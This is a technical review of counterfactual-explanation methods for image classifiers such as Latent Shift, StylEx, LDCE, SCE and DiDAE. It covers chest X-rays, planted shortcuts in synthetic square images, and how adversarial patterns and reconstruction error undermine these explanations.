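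Sobieski and Biecek try to separate relevant changes from irrelevant ones. They move from the original image to an edited version in small steps. For each pixel, they divide the change in the classifier's score at each step by the change in that pixel, average the results, and multiply by the pixel's total change. The resulting map for a smiling face highlights the teeth and the tip of the nose.

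But this calculation changes all the pixels together. If a pixel changes by the same amount at every step, its value on the map equals the whole change in the score, whether or not the classifier uses that pixel. In the first two-pixel example, the edit from (1, 1) to (0, 0.2) lowers the score by 1, so both pixels would get a value of 1, although the classifier ignores the second.

A better test would be to make two versions of the original scan, one with only the edited airways and one with only the edited scarring, and run both the DenseNet and the student on each. Žigutytė and colleagues did something similar when they separated stain from tissue structure. Airways and scarring are harder to separate because scarring can pull the airways open, so a radiologist would have to check that the hybrid scans still look anatomically possible.

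## Chest X-rays: searching the latent space while keeping the image classifier

DiffExplainer used a latent classifier to choose each edit and the image classifier only to check it. The image classifier f can instead guide the search itself, as it does in REVISE, so the latent classifier isn't necessary. This removes surrogate disagreement from the earlier decomposition. The reconstruction change remains, and it is still unclear whether the visible edit caused the change in score.

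### One gradient through the decoder

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, explained chest X-ray classifiers in this way. Their method, Latent Shift, encodes an X-ray as z, computes one gradient and moves the code along it:

z' = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z

A positive λ should raise the score and a negative λ should lower it. REVISE recomputes the gradient after every step, but Latent Shift follows a single straight line. The researchers decode the codes for several values of λ and join the images into a short animation, in which an enlarged heart might shrink to normal size.

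They choose the range of λ so that the prediction falls by 30% and rises by 5%, because the disease was easiest to see when the animation removed it. A prediction that starts at 0.9 would still be above 0.5 after the 30% drop, so an animation doesn't always contain a counterfactual in the strict sense.

Cohen and colleagues trained the autoencoder separately from the classifiers, so it can be used with any classifier that has a gradient. They used it with three existing DenseNet121 classifiers. Long latent codes gave spotty changes that didn't clearly alter the disease. Shorter codes seemed to control the size of the heart, but the shortest lost small features such as the ribs. They settled on 4,608 numbers for X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels, or about one number for every 11 pixels.

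The Latent Shift paper tests whether its explanations depend on the classifier by replacing the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer. As more layers were randomized, maps of the pixels that Latent Shift changed lost their resemblance to the original maps faster than maps from three gradient methods did. The decoder alone therefore doesn't determine the explanations, though it could still distort them.

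### The score before any edit

Cohen and colleagues also measured the reconstruction change, using 500 X-rays for each combination of classifier, disease and label. Encoding and decoding lowered the prediction by an average of 0.12 for X-rays with the disease and 0.04 for those without it. The table gives average predictions for two of the classifiers, XRV-all and JF Healthcare. Effusion is fluid around the lungs.

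| Classifier and disease | With disease, original → reconstruction | Without disease, original → reconstruction | Gap between the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRV-all, enlarged heart | 0.53 → 0.40 | 0.19 → 0.13 | 0.34 → 0.27 |
| XRV-all, effusion | 0.55 → 0.45 | 0.22 → 0.19 | 0.33 → 0.26 |
| JF Healthcare, enlarged heart | 0.70 → 0.50 | 0.29 → 0.36 | 0.41 → 0.14 |
| JF Healthcare, effusion | 0.54 → 0.32 | 0.18 → 0.22 | 0.36 → 0.10 |

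Reconstruction with the same autoencoder removes about a fifth of the gap for XRV-all and about two-thirds or more for JF Healthcare. JF Healthcare's classifier seems to rely more on detail that the autoencoder discards, or to be more easily disturbed by the reconstruction. The averages don't show how well either classifier still ranks the X-rays, so it would help to know their AUC on reconstructions.

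This complicates comparisons between classifiers. In one example, Latent Shift suggested that JF Healthcare's classifier recognised an enlarged heart mostly from one side of the heart, while XRV-all used both sides. But the explanation only shows how a classifier responds to decoded images, so JF Healthcare's classifier might also use the other side, through detail that the decoder can't reproduce.

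### Two radiologists and 240 predictions

In a reader study, two radiologists judged 240 positive predictions by XRV-all, half of which were wrong. They viewed each prediction once with three gradient maps and once with Latent Shift, and rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

With Latent Shift, radiologists' confidence in correct predictions rose by 0.15 points (p = 0.01). Their confidence in wrong predictions, which a useful explanation should lower, rose by 0.04 points, though this change was not statistically significant (p = 0.57). The gain for correct predictions is also small, and the initials of one radiologist match those of a co-author. Cohen and colleagues warn that a model's predictions may make readers overconfident.

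In their comments, both radiologists doubted the model's predictions of pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. One was sure that the model sometimes predicted it only because the X-ray showed a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. The areas that Latent Shift changed for pneumothorax hardly overlapped with those that experts had marked (0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1), although the classifier's AUC was 0.78. The low overlap is consistent with the model relying on the tube, but the gradient maps overlapped just as little, and the X-rays may have too low a resolution to show the thin edge of a collapsed lung. Erasing the tube from an X-ray and running the classifier again would test this directly.

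### A decoder that learned to fool the classifier

Martinsson (2026) tried to avoid the search altogether in a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Interpreting Machine Learning Models using Conditional Counterfactual Generation*. The decoder receives a code of 256 numbers and a requested classifier score, and is meant to generate the patient's X-ray as it would look with that score. Martinsson trained it on two tasks. When the requested score was the classifier's actual prediction, the decoder had to reconstruct the X-ray. When the requested score was random, it had to generate an image that the classifier would give that score.

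The image classifier, which detects effusion, had an AUC of 0.839. Its scores for the decoded images matched the requested scores almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.993, where 1 is an exact match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. But the images contained artificial patterns that looked nothing like fluid. The same patterns appeared in the difference between images with requested scores of 1 and 0, averaged over 1,000 X-rays, so the decoder had learned to change the score using the same patterns for every patient.

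Giving reconstruction more weight in the loss made the patterns fainter but left R² at 0.993. Martinsson also added a loss that compares images by the features another network extracts from them. This loss is meant to match human perception better than pixel error does, but patterns remained.

Martinsson then trained a small network, called the editor here, to change the code according to the requested score. In one version, Martinsson paired the editor with a new classifier trained on the codes.

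| What Martinsson trained | Classifier | R² | Visible difference between scores of 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| autoencoder that receives the requested score | image classifier | 0.993 | the same artificial patterns in every X-ray |
| autoencoder and editor together | image classifier | 0.990 | none |
| editor only, autoencoder frozen | image classifier | −0.18 | whole lungs fill or clear, blurred |
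| editor only, autoencoder frozen | new latent classifier | 0.80 | lower lungs fill or clear |

Martinsson found the second result counterintuitive because the scores changed as requested but the images looked the same. The decoded images must differ somehow, since the same classifier gives them different scores. The most likely explanation is an adversarial pattern too faint to see.

The last version produced the expected change, since fluid collects at the bottom of the lungs. But it explains the latent classifier, which had an AUC of only 0.776, and its R² is based on that classifier's scores for edited codes rather than for decoded images. Martinsson concluded that interpreting the latent classifier does not seem equivalent to interpreting the image classifier. Even for the latent classifier, the white areas may not represent effusion, because more than 99% of the X-rays labelled with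 effusion were also labelled with lung opacity, a general term for white areas in the lungs.

The third version is the closest to Latent Shift because it keeps both the image classifier and a frozen decoder. It avoided the artificial patterns but barely controlled the score. Martinsson stopped its training early, after far fewer passes through the data than the last version had, and suggests that longer training might help. The decoder, which has only 256 numbers as input, may also be unable to produce the features the image classifier responds to.

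### How a pattern passes through a frozen decoder

Freezing the decoder stops it from learning to fool the classifier, but it may already be able to draw a pattern that does. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) ran a gradient search through the frozen autoencoder of an image generator and got only imperceptible, adversarial changes. Such autoencoders are built to make reconstructions look the same as the originals, so they have to keep a lot of fine detail.

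An invented example shows how a visible change can hide an adversarial one. Suppose one coordinate of the code controls the size of the heart and another controls a faint texture spread over the whole X-ray. The classifier is much more sensitive to the texture. Latent Shift then gives the following edit for λ = 1, if we treat the decoder and classifier as linear:

| | Heart size | Faint texture |
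|---|---|---|
| image change per unit of code | 3 | 0.5 |
| score change per unit of image change | 0.1 | 2 |
| gradient with respect to the code | 0.3 | 1 |
| image change after the edit | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| score change after the edit | 0.09 | 1 |

The heart changes more than the texture, and more visibly, but the texture causes 92% of the rise in the score. A radiologist watching the animation would conclude that the classifier relies on heart size, and running the image classifier on the decoded X-ray would seem to confirm this.

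A shorter code might remove the texture, which would fit Cohen and colleagues' finding that long codes gave spotty changes, but it might also remove a hairline fracture. To find out which part of an edit changes the score, someone could blur the difference between the reconstruction and the edited image, add the blurred difference to the original X-ray, and run f on the result. If the score hardly changes, fine detail caused most of the edit's effect.

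### Training the generator with the classifier

A generator is more likely to draw the features a classifier uses if the classifier takes part in its training. Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, did this in StylEx, which trains an encoder and a GAN generator for one particular classifier. The generator receives the classifier's output for the original image along with the code. The training loss includes

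KL(f(x') ‖ f(x))

where x' is the reconstruction of x. This term penalises the reconstruction change directly, so the generator can't ignore a small detail that matters to f.

StylEx then changes the generator's style coordinates one at a time and selects those that affect f's output most on average. The researchers measured how often changing up to ten of these coordinates flipped the decision, and repeated the test with a generator trained without the classifier.

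| Decision | Flip rate, trained without the classifier | Flip rate, trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| retina, swelling from diabetes | 0.0% | 100% |
| leaves, healthy or sick | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |

Training the generator with the classifier made little difference for faces. For retinas, the generator trained without the classifier produced only images of healthy eyes, so its images could not explain a diagnosis of disease. This is strong evidence that a generator trained only to produce realistic images can miss the feature a classifier uses, especially when the feature is small.

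Martinsson's first decoder is evidence of the opposite danger, because it also learned from a classifier's scores. StylEx has two protections that this decoder lacked. A discriminator penalises unrealistic images, and the classifier loss trains the generator to preserve the original score rather than reach an arbitrary one. But a faint pattern could also preserve the score, and the discriminator might not detect it.

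Lang and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the features StylEx had found. Participants saw animations of two features and had to say which one a new animation showed. They were correct 92% to 98% of the time for faces, leaves, and cats and dogs. The visible changes are therefore consistent and easy to tell apart, though the study doesn't show that they cause the whole change in score. It also didn't include retinal images, where training with the classifier helped most, but the researchers report that the main features in those images matched known signs of the disease.

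Training the generator with the classifier also has a practical drawback. Cohen and colleagues objected that earlier methods by Singla and colleagues train the two together, so these methods cannot explain an existing classifier. StylEx can, but it needs a new generator for each classifier. A hospital comparing three classifiers with StylEx would therefore also be comparing three generators, whereas Latent Shift uses the same autoencoder for all three.

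### Filtering the classifier's gradient

Farid and colleagues used a generator trained separately from the classifier f and tried to remove the adversarial part of f's gradient. Their method, LDCE, adds noise to the image's latent code and uses a diffusion model to remove it in steps. At each step, the gradient of f steers the code towards the target class.

The diffusion model can predict the noise with or without the target class as input. Moving the code along the difference between the two predictions makes it more typical of that class, so the diffusion model also acts as a classifier. At each position in the code, LDCE measures the angle between this difference and the gradient of f. It keeps the gradient where the angle is below a threshold and sets it to zero elsewhere.

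On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, filtering improved FID from 21.7 to 14.0. FID measures realism by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. But filtering also reduced the flip rate for a ResNet-50 classifier from 98.4% to 83.1%. Some of the lost flips were probably adversarial. Others may have come from features that the classifier really uses but the diffusion model doesn't associate with the class.

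In the earlier experiment, every abnormal X-ray had the word "PNEUMONIA" in the corner. A diffusion model trained on ordinary X-rays would not have learned to connect that corner with disease, so the filter would probably remove the gradient there and hide the feature the classifier relies on. If it were trained on the altered X-rays instead, it would have learned the same shortcut, and the filter would probably keep the gradient. LDCE is therefore most likely to hide dependencies that only the classifier has, which are among the most important for an audit to find.

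Counterfactuals that pass the filter can still be informative. LDCE's counterfactuals suggested that ResNet-50 misclassifies young bald eagles because they don't yet have white heads. The researchers found 50 photographs of young bald eagles online, and the classifier got 88% of them wrong. The counterfactuals also suggested weaknesses on painted wooden spoons and closed-toe sandals, and the classifier got 74% and 48% of those photographs wrong. These results are better evidence than a flipped prediction on a decoded image, because the photographs never went through a decoder. But all three mistakes make sense to people, and a filter of this sort should let such mistakes through.

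*CLEAR* uses a gentler filter. Its generator moves a noisy code towards a realistic image, and at each step it has a direction of travel, v. The classifier pushes the code in another direction, u. If u points partly against v, the method splits u into a part along v and a part at right angles to it. It keeps the part at right angles and weakens only the opposing part, by the fraction

β = −cos(u, v) / 0.5, limited to between 0 and 1

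For example, if the cosine is −0.3, β is 0.6 and 40% of the opposing part remains. Across five tasks with faces and animals, the method kept 83.3% to 88.8% of the opposing part.

For edits that add or remove a smile, the paper compares this with keeping or removing all of it:

| Opposing part of the classifier's push | Flip rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| keep all | 99.7% | 4.47 |
| weaken according to the conflict | 99.6% | 2.18 |
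| remove all | 95.6% | 3.66 |

Removing the whole opposing part lowers the flip rate by about four percentage points and gives less realistic images than weakening it. So a gradient may be useful even when it opposes the generator's direction. That direction doesn't depend on the target class here, so an unusual feature can remain without matching how another model represents that class. It may still disappear if it makes the image less realistic.

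The method also edits only a region chosen using a heat map of the classifier's response. For smiles, this region is 5% of the pixels plus a small margin. The method copies the original pixels everywhere else, so reconstruction changes nothing outside the region. But if the heat map misses a chest tube or a label in the corner, the finished image can't show that the classifier uses it.

### Explaining one black box with another

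In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) argue against using generators at all, because doing so explains one black box with another. They say this makes it hard to tell whether a change comes from the classifier, the search or what the generator learned about realistic images. Latent Shift's reconstruction changes and Martinsson's patterns are both examples of this problem.

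Their alternative edits pixels directly. It starts with scans that the classifier labels as diseased and covers parts of each one to find a small set of pixels that is enough to keep the label. To explain a scan labelled healthy, it finds the most similar diseased scan and lists the brightness values of the pixels in that scan's set. It then places a rectangle on the healthy scan and moves the pixels inside it towards the nearest values on the list. If the label doesn't change, it takes larger steps and then tries a larger rectangle. An optional last step smooths the edges.

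Kelly and colleagues tested this on 560 brain MRI images and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labelled negative. With the better of two versions, 85% of the brain images and 67% of the skin images changed label within a fairly small distance of the original. MoPaDi's diffusion autoencoder also changed labels, but its images were much further from the originals. At larger distances, the generators had a higher success rate on skin lesions.

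A GAN trained for comparison produced counterfactuals that were far more similar to each other than the original images were. The researchers take this as evidence that the GAN had learned a single shortcut for all patients, as Martinsson's decoder had. However, they trained both generators with default settings on small datasets, including one of only 110 patients, so tuned generators trained on more data might do better.

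Because the method uses no decoder, reconstruction doesn't alter the image, and pixels outside the edited area stay the same. The change in score therefore comes entirely from the edit. But the method transfers brightness values without their arrangement, so it doesn't copy the shape or texture of a tumour. The result can be a bright patch that no patient would have, and a classifier's response to such an image may be weak evidence of how it classifies real scans.

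Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to audit the classifier and expose any small change that produces a diagnosis without looking like disease. That is a good way to find weaknesses, but the radiologists had a different question to answer with XRV-all, which was whether the classifier had used the right feature in the X-ray in front of them.

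## Synthetic squares: testing explanations against a known shortcut

With real X-rays, researchers rarely know what a classifier relies on, so they can't check directly whether an explanation is right. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) tested counterfactual methods on artificial images with a planted shortcut. Their own method, like DiffExplainer, uses a copy of the classifier to choose the edit and the original classifier to check it. But their copy takes images as input, so no encoder limits what it can learn.

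### A dataset with a known shortcut

Each image in the Square dataset shows a small square on a plain background. Four numbers determine the image: the brightness of the square, the brightness of the background, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. The correct label depends only on whether the square's brightness is above 0.5. In the training data, however, the background is usually bright when the square is bright and dark when the square is dark. In a later version of the test, the square and background matched in this way in 98% of training images.

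The background is easier to learn than the square because it covers far more pixels and hardly changes position. But planting a shortcut doesn't guarantee that a network will use it. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ResNet-18 averaged 51.1% accuracy across the four combinations of bright or dark square and background, weighted equally. A network that used only the background would score 50%. If the ResNet-18 got every image with matching square and background right, it followed the background in about 98% of the conflicting ones. A correct counterfactual should therefore change the background and leave the square alone.

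### Following a smoother copy

The method is called the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, or SCE. It first distills the image classifier f into a copy, f̂, whose output changes more gradually. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, a follow-up, give the copy's training loss as a sum of four terms. One term rewards matching f's outputs, and the other three make the copy smoother:

- MixUp blends two training images and their labels. An image that is 70% one class and 30% another should get probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.
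- Label smoothing replaces a target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one, such as 0.95, which discourages extreme scores.
- Adversarial training adds deliberately perturbed images, as in *Clarity*.

SCE then edits the image in steps. If a positive score means the original class, each step is

z ← z − γ · ∇f̂(d(…d(z + ε)…))

Here z starts as the original image, ε is random noise, d is one denoising step of a diffusion model, and γ is the step size. The gradient passes back through the denoising steps, which suppress parts of it that would make the image unrealistic. To keep the edit small, SCE penalises the total change in the pixels and resets some regions to their original values after each step. To find a second counterfactual, it blocks the changes made in the first.

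The copy's gradient sets the direction of the search, which stops only when the score of the original classifier f falls below a threshold.

An invented example shows why a less exact copy can be a better guide. Suppose the original's score for "bright" depends on the background brightness b, which runs from 0 to 1, as

2b − 1 + 0.1 · sin(100b)

The main trend raises the score by 2 from black to white, while the ripple never shifts it by more than 0.1. But the slope is 2 + 10 · cos(100b), which is negative for about 44% of brightness values. A search in small steps from b = 0.2 would stop at a peak of the ripple less than 0.07 away and never reach the decision boundary near 0.5. A copy with the score 2b − 1 is slightly wrong almost everywhere, but its slope always has the right sign. A copy that also reproduced the ripple would match the original perfectly but be useless for guiding the search.

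Theobald and colleagues found a similar problem on handwritten digits, where the search stalled because the image classifiers' probabilities were nearly flat and then jumped. They solved it by training new classifiers on latent codes. SCE instead uses a smoother classifier that still takes images as input, and it checks the result on the original classifier.

### How to score an explanation

The flip rate is the share of attempts that change the original classifier's decision. The non-adversarial rate tests whether those flips transfer to another network:

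non-adversarial rate = flips that also flip a second copy / all flips of the original

The researchers distill this second copy from f separately, with different random starting weights. Bender and Morik (2026) explain in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* that a pattern that exploits f's particular weights should not fool a network trained from scratch.

The dominant rate measures whether the edits change the feature that the classifier mainly uses:

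dominant rate = R_actual / R_true

R_true is how often the classifier follows the dominant feature when the two features conflict, and R_actual is how often the counterfactuals mainly change that feature. The dominant rate is R_actual / R_true. Suppose the classifier follows the background in 96% of conflicting images. If 48% of the counterfactuals mainly change the background, the dominant rate is 50%. If all of them do, it is 104%, so a value slightly above 100% isn't a problem. Because the measure compares two overall rates, it can't show that each explanation is right for its own image.

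The last measure, Gain, is the share of the classifier's errors that disappear when the counterfactuals are used to retrain it:

Gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / error before

Suppose the original image has a dark square on a dark background, and SCE brightens the background until the classifier's label changes to "bright". A teacher, which is a second classifier trained on data without the shortcut, still labels the square "dark". The edited image is then added to the training data with the label "dark", which weakens the correlation between background and label. If SCE had brightened the square itself, the label "bright" would be correct and the image would not reveal a mistake.

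### Results on the squares

Bender and colleagues compared SCE with three earlier methods, ACE, DiME and FastDiME, and then removed one part of SCE at a time. The earlier methods also use a diffusion model, but they follow the gradient of the original classifier. All values are percentages.

| Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4 | 100.0 | 36.7 | 0.0 |
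| DiME | 31.9 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| FastDiME | 24.0 | 36.7 | 7.4 | −3.3 |
| SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 93.4 |
| SCE without smoothing | 2.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCE without the diffusion model | 48.5 | 41.4 | 55.1 | 32.8 |
| SCE without limits on the edit | 100.0 | 93.6 | 25.8 | 68.7 |
| SCE without blocking earlier changes | 98.0 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 89.9 |

DiME flipped the classifier's decision in almost a third of attempts, but its dominant rate was 0, meaning that none of its successful counterfactuals changed mainly the background. Anyone studying those counterfactuals would therefore miss the shortcut.

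Without smoothing, SCE almost never flipped the decision. The diffusion model, the limits on the edit and the stopping rule were still in place, so the difference comes from using the original's gradient instead of the copy's. The copy doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and the researchers don't report how often the two agree, but its gradient was still far more useful for finding the broad feature that the original uses.

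In the experiments with Global Counterfactual Directions, a proxy trained around a single face was a poor copy of the real classifier, but its edits still flipped the real classifier's prediction on most other faces. The result here strengthens that point, because the search depends on some of the differences between the proxy and the classifier.

However, smoothing alone was not enough. Without the diffusion model, SCE still flipped nearly half of the decisions, but only 41.4% of those flips transferred to the second copy. Without limits on the edit, every attempt succeeded but the dominant rate fell to 25.8%, possibly because the diffusion model had learned that the two brightness values usually match and changed them together, as the decoder did in the two-pixel example. Resetting regions to their original pixels can undo this side effect if the features are in different places, but it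 couldn't separate hair colour from other features of the same hair.

After retraining reduced the classifier's reliance on the shortcut in Bender and colleagues' study, the SCE counterfactuals they show changed the square instead of the background. This suggests that the earlier counterfactuals changed the background because of the classifier, and not simply because the diffusion model changes backgrounds most easily, although the evidence consists of selected examples.

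### Faces with a copyright tag

For a more realistic test, the researchers added a mark resembling a copyright tag to the bottom right corner of face photographs. The mark was correlated with smiling, the label the classifier had to learn. The table also gives the share of all attempts that flipped both the original and the second copy, calculated from the first two columns.

| Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Both flip | Gain |
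|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 19.0 | 37.8 |
| DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 69.6 |

Only about one in eight of DiME's flips transferred, and retraining on its images hardly helped, even though its flip rate was similar to SCE's.

SCE's advantage was less clear in other tests. On faces without the tag, DiME flipped every decision and 91.0% of its flips transferred, while SCE flipped 81.0% of decisions and 92.6% of its flips transferred. On tagged faces, with a vision transformer instead of the ResNet-18, SCE's flip rate fell to 66.5% and its non-adversarial rate to 63.9%. On tissue slides where the hospital predicted the tumour label, all of SCE's flips transferred, but it flipped only 53.0% of decisions and its Gain was 22.0%. SCE's advantage was largest where the shortcut was simple and in a separate part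 of the image.

### Is the copy necessary?

The non-adversarial rate may favour SCE, because the copy of the classifier that judges the counterfactuals resembles the copy that guided the search. *SCE-LITE-HQ* trains both copies in much the same way. Even with different starting weights, two smooth copies of one classifier are probably more similar to each other than to the original.

Another result in the same paper helps estimate how much this matters. Zeid and Bender moved the search into the latent codes of Stable Diffusion 3 and scored each decoded image with the smooth copy. They then repeated the search for a blond-hair classifier using other gradients. One was SmoothGrad, which averages the original classifier's gradient over several noisy versions of the image and doesn't require a smooth copy.

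| Gradient that guides the search | Non-adversarial rate |
|---|---|
| original classifier | 44.4% |
| original classifier, averaged by SmoothGrad | 80.0% |
| smooth copy | 86.7% |

SmoothGrad achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement. Since it uses only the original network, the judge's resemblance to the guiding copy can't explain its result. Most of the benefit here seems to come from ignoring small local variations in the score. A distilled copy also does this, but it makes the explanation depend on a second network, as the distance measure of Zaher and colleagues does. The copy's remaining lead of 6.7 points could come from better gradients or from its similarity to the judge. A fairer comparison would use judges that have a different architecture and were not trained to be smooth.

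### What a transfer test gets wrong

The non-adversarial rate penalises explanations of quirks that only the original network has, even when those quirks are dangerous. Suppose a hospital's scanner sometimes leaves faint stripes on an image, and the stripes change the deployed network's diagnosis. A copy trained to ignore small changes may not respond to the stripes. A counterfactual that adds them might then count as unfaithful, even though it correctly describes a fault that could harm patients.

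Bender and colleagues exclude such cases because they want explanations to describe how the classifier varies broadly, and a tiny local irregularity may affect only one image. This makes sense for finding what the classifier mainly relies on, but not for finding how the deployed classifier can fail. An auditor could instead test flips that don't transfer by adding the same pattern to many real scans. If the original classifier's diagnosis changes on most of them, it has a real weakness, even if the copy doesn't share it.

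The test can also fail in the other direction, by passing a meaningless pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data. The same group conceded this in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, published in October 2026. The second copy learns from the original's outputs, so it may well share the weakness. If the pattern also affects the network that measures which features changed, its scores can't reveal the problem either.

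The researchers gave their own method, SCE, as an example. On photographs of faces, it often painted masks and textures that no longer looked like part of a real face, and they attributed its high transfer scores to such edits. In the blond-hair test, 96.5% of its flips had transferred. In the 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues had treated a similar edit more favorably. They presented a black outline around the face, which lowered the score for smiling without altering the smile, as one of two ways to change the classifier's decision. The outline does change the decision, but this doesn't show that the classifier uses outlines on ordinary photographs, which rarely contain them.

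### Can retraining settle the question?

The group now gives Gain the most weight because it is ultimately measured by accuracy on real, balanced test data. They argue that training on meaningless edits does not improve the classifier. Two controls from the retraining study support the claim that Gain depends on informative counterfactuals and correct labels. Adding images that a diffusion model had varied without using the classifier raised accuracy on the squares only from 51.1% to 54.9%. In a separate test with a weaker shortcut, a teacher that accepted or rejected counterfactuals at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

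But Gain has varied widely between the group's own tests on the squares. The values for the retraining study are calculated from its accuracies.

| Test | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and colleagues, original comparison | 0.0 | 9.3 | −3.3 | 93.4 |
| Bender and colleagues, retraining study | 0.0 | 0.0 | 75.7 | 88.8 |
| Bender and Morik | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.8 | 88.8 |
| *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals*, average of four runs | 38.8 | 69.1 | 66.3 | 90.6 |

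SCE did best every time, and its Gain hardly changed. The other methods' results varied so much with the set-up that the large gap in the original comparison is not a reliable estimate of SCE's advantage. The 2026 tests also included diffusion autoencoders, which all had a lower Gain than SCE on the squares. In the retraining study, ACE and SCE performed almost equally on the tagged faces, with accuracies of 79.4% and 79.6% after retraining.

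A high Gain also doesn't mean that most of the explanations are good. In the latest test on the squares, only 8.0% of DiME's attempts flipped both the original and the second copy, yet its Gain was 69.1%. The researchers acknowledge that a few reasonable images may be enough to repair a classifier on simple data. Some meaningless edits may also help, because adding them with correct labels is a form of adversarial training.

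The two measures can rank methods in opposite orders. Zeid and Bender trained a blond-hair classifier on faces in which hair colour was strongly correlated with gender. Only 19.5% of DiME's flips transferred, compared with 98.9% of SCE's, but DiME had the higher Gain, at 21.7% compared with 15.0%. A developer repairing a classifier can accept many bad counterfactuals if the teacher labels them correctly, but a doctor who sees a single counterfactual has no teacher to check it and needs to know whether the feature that changed is the one that changed the diagnosis.

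## Train cars and fireboats: checking latent counterfactuals on the real classifier

Editing features one at a time can show which one changed a decision. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* does this with the disentangled diffusion autoencoder (DiDAE), which moves a latent code along a single direction, such as one for water jets. A linear copy of the classifier selects which edits to decode. The researchers then run the real classifier on the decoded images, which shows how many of the copy's flips also happen in the real classifier.

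### Moving a code along one direction

DiDAE keeps a pretrained encoder fixed and trains only the decoder, which learns to generate images from the encoder's codes. For ImageNet photographs, the encoder is CLIP, which describes each photograph with 768 numbers. As in the systems for spine and lung scans, a noise code supplies the detail that the semantic code leaves out. DiDAE usually stores the noise needed at every denoising step, so decoding an unedited code returns almost exactly the original image. This is less certain for ImageNet, where the decoder first produces a grid of CLIP features and a second network turns the grid into pixels.

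The directions come from a dictionary. If the images have labels such as "blond" and "male", the researchers align the directions with those labels. Otherwise, they can use the directions in which the codes vary most, or a sparse autoencoder, which describes each code as a combination of a few directions from a large set. For photographs, they used a public sparse autoencoder with 6,144 directions.

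The linear copy gives a code z the score g(z) = w·z + b. The researchers fit it to the difference between the real classifier's scores for the two classes. Moving the code by δ along a direction v changes the copy's score by δ(w·v), so the copy's decision flips once the code has moved by

|g(z) / (w·v)|

DiDAE moves the direction's coefficient to the highest or lowest value found in a validation set, regardless of this distance. Suppose a fireboat has a score of 2, and w·v is 0.5 for the water-jet direction. The code has to move by 4 along that direction to reach the boundary. If the boat's water-jet coefficient is 5 and the lowest value in the validation set is 0, the edit moves the code by 5 and the copy's score falls to −0.5. If the coefficient is 3 instead, the score falls only to 0.5 and the copy's decision doesn't flip.

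In the January 2026 version of the method, Bender and Morik instead moved every code far enough to reverse the copy's score exactly. The move would be 8 in the example, but 400 for a direction that hardly affects the copy (w·v = 0.01), which would probably put the code far outside the range the decoder has learned to decode. The newer rule prevents this, but it limits only the coefficient being edited, so the edited code as a whole can still be unlike that of any real photograph.

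### Three checks and what they can miss

To find out which directions a classifier uses, DiDAE fits the copy with a penalty that sets most directions' weights to zero. It then tries the remaining directions on every image and counts three kinds of flip:

| Kind of flip | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| latent flip | the copy's decision changes for the edited code |
| real flip ("ambient" in the paper) | the real classifier's decision also changes for the decoded image |
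| verified flip | after re-encoding, the direction's coefficient has also moved the intended way |

Directions with more verified flips rank higher.

The last check addresses re-encoding error, which Atad and colleagues did not measure for their spine scans. But it requires only that the coefficient move in the right direction. If an edit should lower a coefficient from 5 to 0, a re-encoded value of 4.9 passes. Other coefficients may also change, and one of those changes could have flipped the decision. The researchers were stricter with artificial images that each contain several three-digit numbers, keeping an edit only if re-encoding showed that the chosen number, and no other, had disappeared.

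The checks also can't add directions to the list, only remove them. If the linear copy gives a direction no weight, DiDAE never decodes an edit along it, even if the real classifier depends on it. Such omissions are likely, because a penalty of this kind often keeps only one of several correlated directions. DiffExplainer's student had the same weakness.

### Water jets on fireboats

For one test, the researchers planted a shortcut in a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, had found that ImageNet classifiers associate water jets with fireboats. A classifier trained on the original photographs was at least 99.6% accurate, so there was almost nothing to repair. The researchers therefore kept a fireboat photograph in the training set only if the dictionary's water-jet direction was active, and a lifeboat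 photograph only if it was inactive.

The water-jet direction ranked first. Of its 444 latent flips, only 109 also flipped the real classifier, and 92 passed the last check. A direction that an automatic tool had named "hertfordshire" had the second-most latent flips, 309, but only 4 verified flips. Judged by latent flips alone, it would have looked about two-thirds as important as the water jet.

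This loss may arise because the linear copy is wrong about the edited codes, or because the decoder does not show the change in the image. The paper doesn't report how closely the copy matches the classifier, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from the copy.

Running the copy on the re-encoded image would help separate these causes. If the copy's decision is still flipped but the real classifier's is not, the copy is wrong about that image. If the copy's decision has changed back, decoding has lost at least part of the edit. Counting how many photographs change class after reconstruction alone would also help, because the paper compares each edited image with the original photograph.

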